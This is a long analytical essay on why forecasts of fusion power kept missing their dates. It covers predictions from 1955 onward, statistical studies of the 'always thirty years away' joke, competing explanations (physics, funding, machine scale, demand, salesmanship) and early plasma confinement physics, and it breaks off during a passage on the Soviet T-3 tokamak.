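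Most newspapers reported Cockcroft's estimate as twenty years. Pease (2008), in *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'*, recalls that the scientific paper and the prepared statements were non-committal about the neutrons, and that Cockcroft gave his percentage only after reporters pressed him. R. A. Butler, speaking for the government, told the House of Commons that work "of uncertain duration" remained before fusion could be an economic source of power (Hansard's *Controlled Thermonuclear Reactions*). Further measurements soon showed that the neutrons were not thermonuclear. Cockcroft's dates were also wrong, since even the latest in his range, 2008, has passed.

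When the UN conference met again in Geneva that September, Cockcroft summed up more cautiously. Peter Thonemann, who led the ZETA work, thought it might take ten years to reach break-even, or Q = 1, and then probably at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. Cockcroft agreed. This was a better forecast than "twenty plus" because it named a measurable step and made the later date depend on the earlier one. But no experiment passed break-even until December 2022, 64 years after the conference, and that one used a laser, which nobody had built in 1958.

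Time reported that Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, guessed success would not come "before the end of the 20th century", and he was right. The foreword to the IAEA booklet says instead that Teller predicted fusion energy before the century ended. Time's report is better evidence because it dates from the conference, while the foreword was written fifty years later. Cockcroft's remark that Teller's timescale was longer than his own is consistent with either version.

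Others in Geneva shared Teller's caution. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, said that the separate experiments had not yet brought anyone much nearer the goal. An IAEA official wrote to his director that industrial fusion was a very distant prospect, and left open whether any of the approaches tried so far would work. So by the end of 1958, some specialists would have told anyone who asked that a twenty-year forecast was optimistic.

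### Official dates from 1968 onwards

Confidence returned in the late 1960s. In February 1968, Science News reported a forecast by David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT, under the headline "Power within 30 years". Rose thought that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid, a total of 25 to 35 years, or 1993 to 2003. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints the forecast.

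American officials then began to give Congress dates for break-even. *Fusion* (1979), a review by the US General Accounting Office, collected them. In the 1950s, people had predicted a demonstration reactor within ten years. In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission said it would prove the scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980. In 1973 it said the programme was slightly ahead of schedule and would reach break-even in the late 1970s. In 1975 officials promised break-even with lasers during fiscal 1978. By 1979 the laser date had moved to between 1984 and 1988, and the magnetic date to the mid-1980s.

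GAO's auditors concluded from this list that it was premature to assume anyone had identified all the problems, because parts of the programme were still basic research. They wrote that fusion would not help with the country's near- or medium-term energy needs, and they called its commercial potential "unknown". They also wanted the Department of Energy to say so in its budget requests, which had used phrases such as "commercial fusion power reactors" without explaining how far off these were.

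Department officials and GAO largely agreed on the date but differed in their confidence. The officials expected significant amounts of commercial fusion energy between 2025 and 2050, and GAO accepted that this was possible if every earlier milestone was met on time. The officials were optimistic because of recent results, including a plasma temperature of 60 million degrees at Princeton, while GAO was cautious because of how earlier forecasts had turned out. GAO's caution has proved justified for 47 years, although it is easier to correctly predict that something will not happen soon than to name the year it will.

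A year later, in October 1980, the U.S. Congress took the opposite view, finding in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* that progress was "currently limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". The act's goals were an engineering device with a burning plasma by 1990 and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". Carter (1980), in *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, gave the demonstration plant's date as 2000. The Department of Energy had called an earlier version of the bill unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program*.

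Congress said those goals required the budget to rise by 25 per cent in each of two years and to double within seven. The budget did not rise that much. GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) put the 1983 budget at $466 million, 24 per cent below the level Congress had envisaged. The department no longer planned to build either machine.

The next American dates, a demonstration reactor by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040, came from the National Energy Strategy of the early 1990s, though writers often credit them to the panel of presidential advisers that reviewed the programme in 1995. PCAST's *The U.S. Program of Fusion Energy Research and Development* (1995) judged that the programme had a reasonable probability of meeting those dates or coming close, but only if it was fully funded. The Department of Energy's plan needed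 an average of $645 million a year. The panel did not expect Congress to provide that, so it recommended a programme at about half the cost, which it said meant "surrendering any realistic possibility" of a demonstration reactor by 2025.

The later official dates have not yet passed. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) reports that the 2012 version of the European roadmap aimed for fusion electricity by 2050, and that by 2019 the roadmap's managers expected the demonstration plant to start operating in the 2050s. The review also quotes a 2021 plan by the US National Academies to have a pilot plant running by 2040, and a British plan to complete a power plant called STEP in 2040.

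| Who and when | Event | Date | Conditions | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955 | Controlled release of fusion energy; later, fusion electricity | 1975 | None | Missed |
| Cockcroft, January 1958 | Practical fusion power | 1968 to 2008, most likely soon after 1978 | None | Missed |
| Thonemann and Cockcroft, September 1958 | Break-even | About 1968 | None | Missed; a laser passed it in 2022 |
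| Teller, 1958 | No practical success this century | To 2000 | None | Held |
| Rose, 1968 | Fusion power on the grid | 1993 to 2003 | Full-scale development by 1973 | Missed |
| US Atomic Energy Commission, 1970 | Proof of scientific feasibility, magnetic | 1980 | None recorded | Missed |
| US officials, 1975 | Break-even, laser | Fiscal 1978 | None recorded | Missed by 44 years |
| GAO, 1979 | No near- or medium-term contribution | No year given | None | Held |
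| US Department of Energy, 1979 | Significant commercial energy | 2025 to 2050 | About $18 billion to prove commercial practicality | Open |
| US Congress, 1980 | Engineering device; demonstration plant | 1990; about 2000 | Budget doubles in seven years | Lapsed; nobody built either |
| US National Energy Strategy, reviewed by PCAST in 1995 | Demonstration reactor; commercial plants | About 2025; about 2040 | About $645 million a year | First date lapsed; second open |
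| European roadmap, 2012 | Fusion electricity | 2050 | Completion of ITER's programme | Open, but since moved to the 2050s |
| US National Academies, 2021 | Pilot plant running | 2040 | Construction starts by 2035 | Open |
| UK government, STEP | Power plant | 2040 | Not stated | Open |

Congress and the National Energy Strategy set target dates that depended on funding that never came, so those dates are poor evidence of what anyone thought about the physics. The break-even promises are better evidence, because the government did build the main machines that officials had in mind. In 1979 the department expected its new tokamak at Princeton to reach break-even in the mid-1980s, and in 1983 it still hoped for 1986. Princeton ran the machine for years but never reached break-even. Rafelski and Steinmetz note that no magnetic machine has reached it since. The European tokamak JET set the record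 of 0.63 in 1997, where break-even is 1.

### "Thirty years away, and always will be"

Every forecast of fusion electricity in the table put it at least 20 years away. The predicted wait was 20 years in 1955, a little over 20 in 1958, 25 to 35 in 1968, 20 in 1980, over 30 in the early 1990s and 38 in 2012.

The earliest printed version of the joke in Takeda and colleagues' list comes from a 1986 panel discussion at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. John Sheffield, a fusion researcher there, said commercial fusion "always seems to be 25 or 30 years away". The punchline appears in BusinessWeek in 1990, where the physicist Robert Park said people had been saying "Fusion is 30 years away—and always will be", and added that it now seemed to be 60 years away. Popik found that quotation and, in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, traces the joke's structure to an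 older one about Brazil, the country of the future. Park was repeating something he had heard, so the spoken joke must predate 1990, and Sheffield's "always" suggests it was familiar by 1986.

Turchi (2022) gives a harsher version in *Fusion power's future*, writing that in sixty years around the field he heard that the reactor was ten years away when the programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and so on. By that rule, the predicted date would move two years later every year. Forecasts that gave a date don't follow this pattern. The American programme was 29 years old in 1980, when Congress aimed for a plant in 20 years, and about 70 when the National Academies aimed for one in 19. Turchi may have been remembering forecasts for commercial plants rather than first plants, and forecasts from unpublished briefings. He also points out that engineers used to tell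 the thirty-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

### Forty-five statements and a curve

Takeda and colleagues tested the joke with data. They found 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that estimated how far away fusion was, and converted the estimates into years. These gave 23 estimates for a first plant on the grid and 26 for a first commercial plant, and they fitted lines and curves to both sets. They concluded that the joke "is proven wrong, technically speaking". In their fitted curve, a first plant was 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 years away twenty years ago, 27.8 years away ten years ago, and 17.8 years away in 2023.

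Their straight-line fits show the wait getting shorter, but neither trend is statistically significant (p = 0.21 for the first plant and 0.17 for the commercial one). One sentence in the paper gives a slope of −0.43 for the first plant and −0.25 for the commercial plant, but the results table and the next sentence swap them. The table must be right, because its figures put the commercial plant further away than the first one in 2023, at about 33 years against 21.

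More seriously, the wait can get shorter even while the predicted date keeps slipping. If forecasters keep predicting the same year, the wait falls by one year every year, a slope of −1. The slope is 0 if the joke is literally true and the wait never changes. Each year the predicted date moves later by one year plus the slope, so a slope of −0.25 means that the date for a first plant slips by nine months a year. The date for a commercial plant slips by about seven months a year. With so few data points, the slope for a first plant could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.66 to +0.15, a range that includes the joke's slope of 0 but excludes the −1 of a fixed date.

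Their curved fits follow the data better and are statistically significant. Adding each fitted wait to its year gives the predicted date:

| Year | Fitted wait for a first plant | Implied date | Slippage over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 | – |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 | 19 years |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 | 9.5 years |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 | None |

Between 1993 and 2023, the predicted date for a first fusion plant moved 28.5 years later, so a plant was still about twenty years away. This matches the joke that fusion is always thirty years away, except that the number is closer to twenty. The date stopped moving in the last decade, which counts in Takeda and colleagues' favour. If that change is real, it would show that forecasters have become steadier, but nobody can check whether they are right until 2041.

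Both figures in this calculation are shaky because the data are thin. Only one of the 23 estimates for a first plant dates from before 2000. It reads "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away", and the past tense suggests that this 1989 remark may describe what people used to think. The fitted 19.3 years for 1993 therefore depends heavily on a single ambiguous remark. The 17.8 years for 2023 comes from the end of the fitted curve, just past the last data point, where such fits are least reliable. One of the recent estimates that lower it is a date of 2035 for the first burning plasma, which is a physics milestone rather than a power plant.

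The commercial estimates have a different problem, since by a fair count 11 of the 26 are versions of the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. The review records one as a forecast of 50 years, although it comes from a book that its author wrote partly "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away". Takeda and colleagues defend including the jokes by saying that writers choose which number to quote, so the number reflects their own expectations. In their sample, the number in the joke is 50 from 1996 to 2011, then 40, then 30 from 2018, the same rise and fall they find in the commercial estimates as a whole. But Popik's examples include the thirty-year version in 2006, 2010 and 2014, so the shift from 50 to 30 may have more to do with which jokes the search found than with what scientists believed.

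A popular book on fusion said in 2005 that a power plant could be putting electricity into the grid within 30 years. Its 2012 edition still said 30 years, which moved the implied date from 2035 to 2042.

### The same kind of data, read the other way

Rafelski and Steinmetz replotted a similar collection of forecasts in 2026, covering predictions from 1986 to 2025. They put the predicted year, rather than the wait, on the vertical axis, which makes slippage easy to see. A diagonal line marks where the predicted year equals the year of the prediction, and forecasts will meet it when fusion arrives. Forecasts that keep giving the same year form a level line, while forecasts that are always thirty years away form a line that stays thirty years above the diagonal and rises by one year each year. Rafelski and Steinmetz shade everything more than sixty years ahead as a "shot in the dark".

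They fitted straight lines to the forecasts for demonstration and commercial fusion and concluded that a conventional magnetic reactor would not be available "in the foreseeable future". Three years earlier, Takeda and colleagues had examined similar evidence and saw accelerating progress.

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of fit. Extending Takeda and colleagues' straight lines, rather than their curves, gives a wait of zero in about 2100 for a commercial plant and in about 2105 for a first plant. A commercial plant cannot open before the first plant, so neither date is credible. The lines summarise old forecasts, so they contain no information about plasmas, magnets or budgets beyond what the forecasters had.

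Rafelski and Steinmetz also conclude more than the plot supports. They say the forecasts cover all fusion projects, yet they use them against magnetic confinement in particular, which they dislike for other reasons. They then make their own forecast, saying they would be surprised if no fusion reactor unrelated to ITER, the large international tokamak, were operating before 2039. That is thirteen years away, sooner than most of the official plans.

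Collections like these are biased by how forecasts are made, reported and found. Takeda and colleagues searched for phrases such as "years away" and "always years", which will find jokes and round numbers more easily than a dated milestone in a technical plan. They acknowledge that their search was not systematic. People who think the date is unknowable, as Strauss did in 1955, give no number and so don't appear on the graph. Those who do name a year are probably more hopeful than their colleagues. Journalists then shorten what they say. Cockcroft's range of 10 to 50 years became 20, and the 1995 panel's dates were repeated without their budget conditions. The same objection applies to the forecasts in the table, because most of them come from speeches, hearings and laws that somebody had a reason to remember.

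A fairer method is to follow one country's official plans in order, rather than pick out the striking ones. GAO came close to this in 1979 when it lined up what officials had told Congress about break-even. In 1980, the official or semi-official date for a first American plant was about 2000. By the early 1990s it was about 2025, and in 2021 it was 2040. The 2040 date is for a pilot plant, which may be smaller than the plant Congress wanted. Even so, the date moved back about 40 years between 1980 and 2021. Some of that delay came from budgets Congress never approved and some from experiments that fell short, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

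## Five explanations for the missed dates

People who spent their careers in fusion disagree about why it kept missing its predicted dates. Some blame the plasma, others Congress or their own colleagues. Several helped run the American programme, so they know it well but are also explaining decisions they took part in.

### The physics was harder than anyone could have known

Early researchers had reason to hope that magnetic fields could hold a plasma, because they guide particles well in an accelerator. But the particles in an accelerator barely affect one another, while a fusion plasma contains so many that they can move together, create their own fields and escape the field that confines them. *AEC Policy and Action Paper on Controlled Thermonuclear Research* (Bishop, Dean and Post, 2011) reprints the US Atomic Energy Commission's 1966 explanation of this problem to Congress. The commission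 called these instabilities the key issue in all fusion research. It compared the work to basic physics, where "it is impossible to predict in detail the outcome", and declined to say when fusion power would arrive.

Most experiments of the 1950s and 1960s leaked at roughly a rate called Bohm diffusion, according to Meade (2009), in *50 Years of Fusion Research*. The usual formula is:

D = T ÷ 16B

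Here T is the temperature in electronvolts, B is the magnetic field in tesla, and D is the rate of leakage in square metres per second. At 15 keV and 5 tesla, D is about 190, and a plasma two metres in radius would escape in about four thousandths of a second. In a reactor, the plasma must keep its heat for about two seconds. Bohm diffusion increases as the plasma gets hotter, whereas theories based on collisions alone had predicted that leakage would decrease.

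In 1968 the Soviet tokamak T-3 held its heat about thirty times longer than Bohm's formula predicted, and laboratories worldwide switched to tokamaks. In 1981, when several much larger tokamaks were already under construction, experimenters found that confinement worsened as they added heating power, which threatened the new machines' goals. A year later, physicists on the German tokamak ASDEX found a better way of running the plasma, called H-mode, which became the basis for ITER. *Physical Origin of H-Mode* (2024) was still proposing an explanation for it 42 years later. The paper attributes fusion's entire 70-year delay to turbulence and the inability to control it.

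Laser fusion had a similar history. In the late 1960s, idealised calculations suggested that about one kilojoule of laser energy would be enough for break-even. By the mid-1980s, experiments had raised the estimate to around a megajoule, a thousand times more.

If surprises in the physics caused the delay, forecasts should have failed because of things researchers discovered later. Well-funded machines should have fallen short too, and laboratories in different countries should have run into the same trouble. Evidence that somebody had identified the particular obstacles in advance and been ignored would count against this explanation. General warnings that fusion would be hard, like Strauss's in 1955, are weaker evidence. Ring-shaped pinches, the family of machines that included ZETA, are an awkward case for the explanation. According to the 1966 paper, they had once taken up a large part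 of the world's effort and proved "hopelessly unstable", as theorists had calculated they would.

### The dates depended on money that never came

Stephen Dean helped write the 1966 paper, and in the 1970s he directed the government's work on magnetic confinement systems. He later led Fusion Power Associates, a non-profit foundation, and became the best-known advocate of the view that the government never provided the money needed to meet the dates it announced. Dean opens his 2002 article in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* by charging that fusion had been ready for engineering development for more than 20 years but "a weak-willed government" would not manage or fund it.

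Dean argues that the dates were plans that depended on funding. In 1976 the government's energy research agency published a plan for a series of test machines. Under the plan, a demonstration plant could supply the grid by 2000 if the government built the machines promptly. Congress wrote that goal into law in 1980, but no major new machine in the series followed the Princeton tokamak, whose construction had begun in 1976. Around 1990 an advisory committee recommended 2025 as the new target, assuming the magnetic fusion budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year, about 39 per cent of the planned amount.

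The committee had also assumed that the government would build the Compact Ignition Tokamak, a $700 million machine designed to burn for five seconds at a time. The Department of Energy withdrew it in 1989 because nobody could guarantee that it would ignite, and officials cancelled a larger replacement in 1991. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) says that magnetic fusion would probably have achieved ignition by then if the government had built it. Meade calculated that it would have reached a Q of 35, but he used a confinement formula from 1998. His result therefore shows that the machine might well have worked, but not that anyone could have known this in 1989.

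Other programme leaders add that scientific results had little influence on budgets. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future*, traces every large rise and fall in American funding since 1970 to an outside event. The oil shock of 1973 helped raise the magnetic fusion budget from about $30 million a year to more than $300 million by the end of the decade. Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, makes the same argument today in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*. He says fusion was funded "at a sub-critical level" for much of its history.

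If inadequate funding explains the missed dates, dates should slip after budget cuts and hold when the money arrives, and countries with steadier funding should be ahead. The strongest evidence against this explanation would be a machine that a government paid for but still missed its target. The Princeton tokamak, which never reached break-even, is an obvious candidate.

### The field committed itself to large, slow machines

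A larger plasma holds its heat for longer, so each generation of tokamaks was bigger than the last. Robert Hirsch, who ran the American fusion programme from 1972 to 1976, came to think that this had taken the programme in the wrong direction. He and two colleagues argued this in *Fusion Research with a Future*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 1997. The paper describes a "stampede to tokamaks" after the Soviet results, in which laboratories dropped most of their other work. By 1997, about 85 per cent of the American programme was related to tokamaks. The country had spent more than $12 billion on machines for deuterium and tritium, and probably much less than 1 per cent of that on designs for other fuels.

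Size also slows learning. ITER spent about 20 years in design and then well over a decade in construction, according to *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022). International partnership complicates the project further, since each of ITER's seven partners makes its own share of the parts and need not publish what they cost. Hirsch concluded in *Fusion Research* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) that inherently small designs "can progress more rapidly and at lower cost".

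Fusion start-ups also claim advantages over the government programmes. Rafelski and Steinmetz put the point most strongly in one of two opposite views they offer of ITER, calling it "the primary obstacle" to newer approaches because it has tied up so much money and talent. In the other view, ITER kept interest in fusion alive and trained the people a fusion industry will need. Rafelski and Steinmetz promote alternatives of their own, so they have a stake in the argument.

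Defenders of large machines reply that the physics required them. Many questions about plasmas that heat themselves "can be tested only in the largest facilities", according to Princeton University's *Fusion Distillate* (2016). The tokamak was also well ahead of its rivals. *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (Stacey, 1999) estimated that, to serve as a reactor, the tokamak still had to improve its confinement about 20 times, the stellarator (a ring-shaped machine with twisted magnetic fields) about 1,000 times, and most other magnetic designs 100,000 times or more.

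Stacey also put the type of laser fusion that NIF uses at about 100,000. Yet NIF passed Q = 1 in 2022, and no tokamak has done so. This suggests that such a ranking is a poor guide to which approach will pass the next milestone first, though it doesn't refute the ranking, because a reactor needs far more than break-even. It supports Hirsch's call for variety more than his call for small machines, because NIF is also a giant government machine.

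If scale and organisation caused the delay, much of the lost time should have gone on negotiation, redesign and manufacturing rather than on problems with plasmas. Small, independent teams should also have made faster progress for the money they spent. The explanation would be weaker if small machines faced the same physical limits, or if companies without international partners missed their dates just as often.

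### Nobody wanted the reactor

Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at MIT, had worked on fusion for about 20 years when he published "The Trouble with Fusion" in Technology Review in October 1983. His mentor, David Rose, had made the hopeful forecast of 1968. Lidsky accepted that the physicists might well succeed but argued, as quoted by Stacey, that "even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it".

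Lidsky started from the choice of fuel. Fusing deuterium and tritium releases fast neutrons that damage the machine's structure and make it radioactive, so engineers have to surround the plasma with a thick blanket and shield and place the magnets outside. He added up the layers and got a radius of about five metres from the centre of the plasma to the outside of the magnets. He also argued that, for the same rate of heat transfer, the inner wall of a fusion reactor would receive ten times the neutron flux that fuel receives in a fission reactor. The result would be a large, complicated, expensive machine that often broke down. He wanted researchers to take a longer view and look for a reaction that produced no neutrons.

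Stacey replied to Lidsky that better plasma control had cut the five metres to three or four. He argued that neutrons would wear out only the innermost few centimetres of a steel wall each year, and that new alloys would last longer. He wrote that modern airliners were also complex, and that disciplined engineering had made them reliable, but he conceded that Lidsky's worry about complexity "remains today". He added that neutron-free fuels would need 25 to 50 times better confinement than deuterium and tritium.

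Hirsch judged fusion by what buyers had asked for. In 1994 a panel from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research arm of the American utilities, said that fusion plants would have to cost less over their lifetimes than proven competitors, because buyers of a new technology take on extra risk. Stacey was defending fusion, but his projections don't meet that requirement. They put the cost of fusion electricity at about 50 per cent above power from advanced fission plants, 25 per cent above coal and twice that of gas, before any carbon tax.

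Hirsch's most quoted comparison is less secure. His 1997 article cites an estimate from Livermore, the laboratory that now runs NIF, that ITER's core would cost about 30 times as much as the core of a similar fission reactor. In 2015 he reported that ITER's core had over 60 times the mass. Power Magazine's *Fusion Power Illusions, Delusions, and Hope* later described the tokamak as "roughly 60 times more expensive", because Hirsch had used mass as a stand-in for cost. ITER is also a first experiment, and Stacey notes that a fission plant usually costs more outside the reactor than in it. Still, if the core made up only a tenth of a fission plant's cost, a core costing 30 times as much would nearly quadruple the total.

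Many others shared Hirsch and Lidsky's doubts about fusion reactors. Parkins, Krumhansl and Starr (1997) also criticised the engineering in *Insurmountable Engineering Problems Seen as Ruling out 'Fusion Power to the People'*, and Chauncey Starr came from EPRI itself. Daniel Jassby, who worked on fusion experiments at Princeton for 25 years, decided after retiring that a commercial reactor "would cause more problems than it would solve" (*The Guardian view on fusion*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). Supporters pointed out in Physics Today (1997) that outside reviews had repeatedly praised the programme, but a programme can do good research without producing a reactor that a utility would buy.

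This argument explains the missed dates only if weak demand also left the programme without anyone pushing for results. Hirsch contrasts fusion with fission, where Admiral Hyman Rickover had a navy to supply and chose the least sophisticated reactors available. If the argument is right, utilities should have shown little interest in fusion even when the physics was going well, and public funding should have followed the price of oil rather than the results. The argument would be wrong if customers put their own money into fusion plants on ordinary commercial terms. It also does little to explain the failure to reach break-even in the 1970s, as officials had promised. That date passed before Lidsky wrote, and an experiment could reach Q = 1 without any utility wanting a reactor.

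### The dates were made to win support

People who depend on public money have a reason to predict a date near enough to attract funding. Insiders rarely say they did this, but several describe the pressure. Meade lists "pressure for quick results" among the conditions of the 1950s. In 1973, Representative Craig Hosmer interrupted Hirsch's reading of a position paper to a congressional committee to ask whether it was "deliberately, inadvertently or inescapably vague". Hirsch explained that his staff had not yet worked out detailed plans, and Hosmer settled on "inescapably", according to Physics Today.

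The budget and the need for a prompt result helped to decide what the fusion programme would promise. After the oil shock, Conn recalls, the question became "What can you deliver, and on what timetable?" At a meeting between Christmas and New Year in 1974, officials asked for a machine that would demonstrate fusion's potential for no more than $100 million. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had studied a machine that aimed at ignition, but it would have cost far more. Princeton offered one that gave up on ignition and used a beam of fast nuclei to reach break-even more cheaply. The government chose Princeton's design, which eventually cost more than $300 million, partly because of inflation.

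A forecaster can also be too hopeful without trying to sell anything. Dittmar, who thinks commercial fusion will never happen, writes in *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) that the speed of fission's success left "most of us" with a "euphoric and blind belief" in progress. Salesmanship and sincere optimism both produce dates that are too early, so telling them apart would require knowing what the forecasters said in private.

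If the dates were mainly a way to raise money, they should cluster around budget decisions and be earlier than the same people's private estimates, and scientists with nothing to gain should have given later dates. Officials who asked for support but refused to name a date would count against this explanation, and the Atomic Energy Commission did this in 1966, in a paper for the committees that oversaw its programme and budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* finds that uncertainty about timing recurs in Congress's own reports, so Congress was not easily fooled. After the cuts of 1996, the department's advisers proposed a programme with no target date for a demonstration plant. People who used dates only to raise money would be unlikely to do that, though Congress had by then told the department to stop working to a schedule.

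### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Most of these explanations can be partly true at the same time. The Compact Ignition Tokamak lost its funding because physicists could not promise that it would ignite, and they could not find out without building it. Dean and the commission's scientists could both accept that physics and money held the project back.

Dean and Hirsch also agree that the American programme became too narrow. Dean says that managers cut other magnetic approaches in the 1980s to protect the tokamak from falling budgets. According to the American Institute of Physics, Martha Krebs, who ran the Department of Energy's Office of Energy Research, mentioned tight budgets in 1994 when she explained the department's focus on the tokamak. Hirsch blames "tribalism" among the officials who handed out the money. The two men's main disagreement is over what a larger budget would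 have achieved. Dean thinks it would have led to ignition and then a power plant, while Hirsch thinks it would have led to bigger tokamaks that no utility would order.

Lidsky's argument is harder to reconcile with Dean's. If the reactor was never worth having, the government officials Dean calls "weak-willed" were right to stop paying for it.

The disagreement over the forecasters' motives is subtler, because a date that depends on funding is both a plan and a request for money. The 1976 plan can be read as either. Judging the

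 motives behind it requires knowing whether the forecasters expected to meet the date if Congress provided the money.

Four questions separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Was the difficulty foreseeable? | Would money have bought the dates? | Would another organisation of the work have been faster? | Would success have been worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder physics | No | Probably not | Not by much | Leaves this open |
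| Missing money | By 1976, well enough to plan around | Yes, or nearly | Perhaps, but funding mattered more | Yes |
| Large, slow machines | Leaves this open | Not if spent on the same machines | Yes | Yes, with a smaller design |
| Unwanted reactor | The engineering problems were | Perhaps, for a plant without buyers | Only if it pursued a different reactor | No |
| Dates made to win support | Enough to make an honest forecaster doubt the dates | Probably not | Leaves this open | Leaves this open |

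The same questions apply to current forecasts. Paz-Soldan says the field is converging on a "decadal timescale" for pilot plants, but only with sustained investment and technical progress, so his forecast is conditional, like the 1976 plan. The source of funding has changed more than the form of the forecasts. Private investors had put roughly $7 billion into fusion by 2024, and one federal programme pays companies only after they reach agreed technical targets. Missing a target is therefore more costly, but companies also need optimistic dates to attract investors. John Holdren, who led the presidential panel that reviewed the American programme in 1995, warns in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024) that the current enthusiasm could become the latest turn in a "long cycle of overoptimism". He says he would bet against a successful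 commercial reactor before 2050.

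## Could the physics difficulties have been foreseen?

Fusion forecasters missed dates both because of problems nobody had met before and because they ignored known ones. Most of the trouble concerned how fast heat escapes from a plasma. In the 1950s, physicists could choose between two estimates of that rate that differed by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### How a plasma loses its heat

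A charged particle spiralling around a magnetic field line can't easily move across it. When it collides with another particle, it shifts sideways by about the radius of its spiral. Repeated collisions send it on a random walk towards the wall, at a rate of roughly:

D = ρ²ν

Here ρ is the radius of the spiral and ν is the number of collisions per second. A stronger field tightens the spiral, so doubling the field cuts the leakage to a quarter. Under Bohm's formula, which described most early machines better, doubling the field only halves the leakage.

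In a plasma two metres in radius at 15 keV, with a field of 5 tesla and 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, the nuclei spiral with a radius of about 4 millimetres and collide about 30 times a second. These figures give a diffusion coefficient, D, of about 0.0005 square metres per second, compared with 190 from Bohm's formula.

| | Collisions alone | Bohm's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of doubling the magnetic field | Heat lasts four times as long | Heat lasts twice as long |
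| Effect of a hotter plasma | Slightly slower leakage | Faster leakage |
| Confinement time in this example | About 25 minutes | About 0.004 seconds |

A reactor needs a confinement time of about two seconds. In a ring-shaped machine the particles drift on wider orbits, which can make collisional leakage tens of times faster, but the collisional estimate is still well above two seconds. Confinement would have seemed nearly solved to anyone who trusted that estimate and hopeless to anyone who trusted Bohm's.

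Lyman Spitzer, the Princeton astrophysicist who proposed the stellarator in 1951, used the collisional estimate. *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton* (Stix, 1998) describes Spitzer's calculation for a plasma 50 centimetres in radius at 100 million degrees. Each centimetre of its length would generate 37,000 watts of fusion power and lose 510 watts as radiation and 530 through collisions. The helium nuclei would leave about 7,400 watts in the plasma, seven times the losses and enough to easily keep it hot. At the Bohm rate, the same plasma would have lost about 60 million watts per centimetre, over a thousand times the fusion power.

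Spitzer could have known about the faster rate, because the physicist David Bohm had published his formula for it in 1949, after studying electric arcs in magnetic fields during wartime work on separating uranium. But arcs are crude and noisy, and it was reasonable to hope that a well-designed machine would do better.

Spitzer suggested the name Project Matterhorn because the work seemed as difficult as climbing a mountain, according to Hammett (2013). Ellis (1958), a physicist on the project, described the stellarator in Princeton's alumni magazine. In a note to readers, he admitted that he had minimised the "formidable technological difficulties" ahead so that the article would be accessible.

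Plasma can also escape all at once. In a pinch, a current through the plasma creates a magnetic field that squeezes it into a column. If the column bends slightly, the field lines crowd together on the inside of the bend and push the column further out, and the plasma hits the wall within millionths of a second. Martin Kruskal and Martin Schwarzschild at Princeton published the theory of this instability in 1954. Theorists also found that adding a strong field along the column could prevent it. In a ring, each field line should travel the long way round more than once for every turn it makes the short way round. Designers could use this rule to calculate a safe current before building a machine.

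Turbulence is harder to calculate. The plasma is hot in the middle and cool at the edge, and this difference drives small eddies that carry heat outwards, much as boiling water carries heat up from the bottom of a pan. The plasma stays in place but steadily loses heat. Theorists in the 1950s and 1960s could often work out when eddies would start to grow, but they couldn't calculate how much heat the eddies would carry once they had grown and begun to interfere with one another, so researchers had to build machines and measure it.

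### ZETA and the wrong neutrons

Harwell's announcement about ZETA in January 1958 rested on two measurements. The machine produced neutrons, and the light from impurities in its plasma suggested temperatures of up to five million degrees. Atoms that move faster emit light over a wider spread of wavelengths, so the spread indicates temperature. But ZETA's plasma was churning as a whole, which also widened the spread. Wurzel and Hsu put the temperature at 0.09 keV, about a million degrees, at which fusion would have produced practically no neutrons.

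Basil Rose, a Harwell physicist, found the source of the neutrons by measuring their energies in different directions. In a hot plasma the nuclei move in all directions equally, so the neutrons should have the same average energy whichever way they leave. But neutrons leaving in one direction along the current had more energy than those leaving in the opposite direction. Electric fields in the unstable plasma had accelerated a small number of nuclei, which then hit the rest like a beam.

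Harwell had been told about this danger in April 1956, when the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov explained in a lecture there that Soviet pinches had also produced neutrons, which were not thermonuclear. The mistake over ZETA was therefore avoidable, and it is weak evidence about whether the physics was foreseeable. ZETA kept its heat for about a ten-thousandth of a second, and its triple product was over three million times too small for ignition. A forecaster with accurate measurements in 1958 would have had much less reason to predict "twenty plus" years.

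### T-3, a surprise in the other direction

At a conference in Novosibirsk in August 1968, Lev Artsimovich's team reported a welcome surprise: their T-3 tokamak kept its heat far longer than Bohm's formula predicted. Many Western physicists doubted the reported temperature because the team had inferred it from the plasma's effect on the magnetic field, and a few very fast electrons could have produced the same signal in a much colder plasma.

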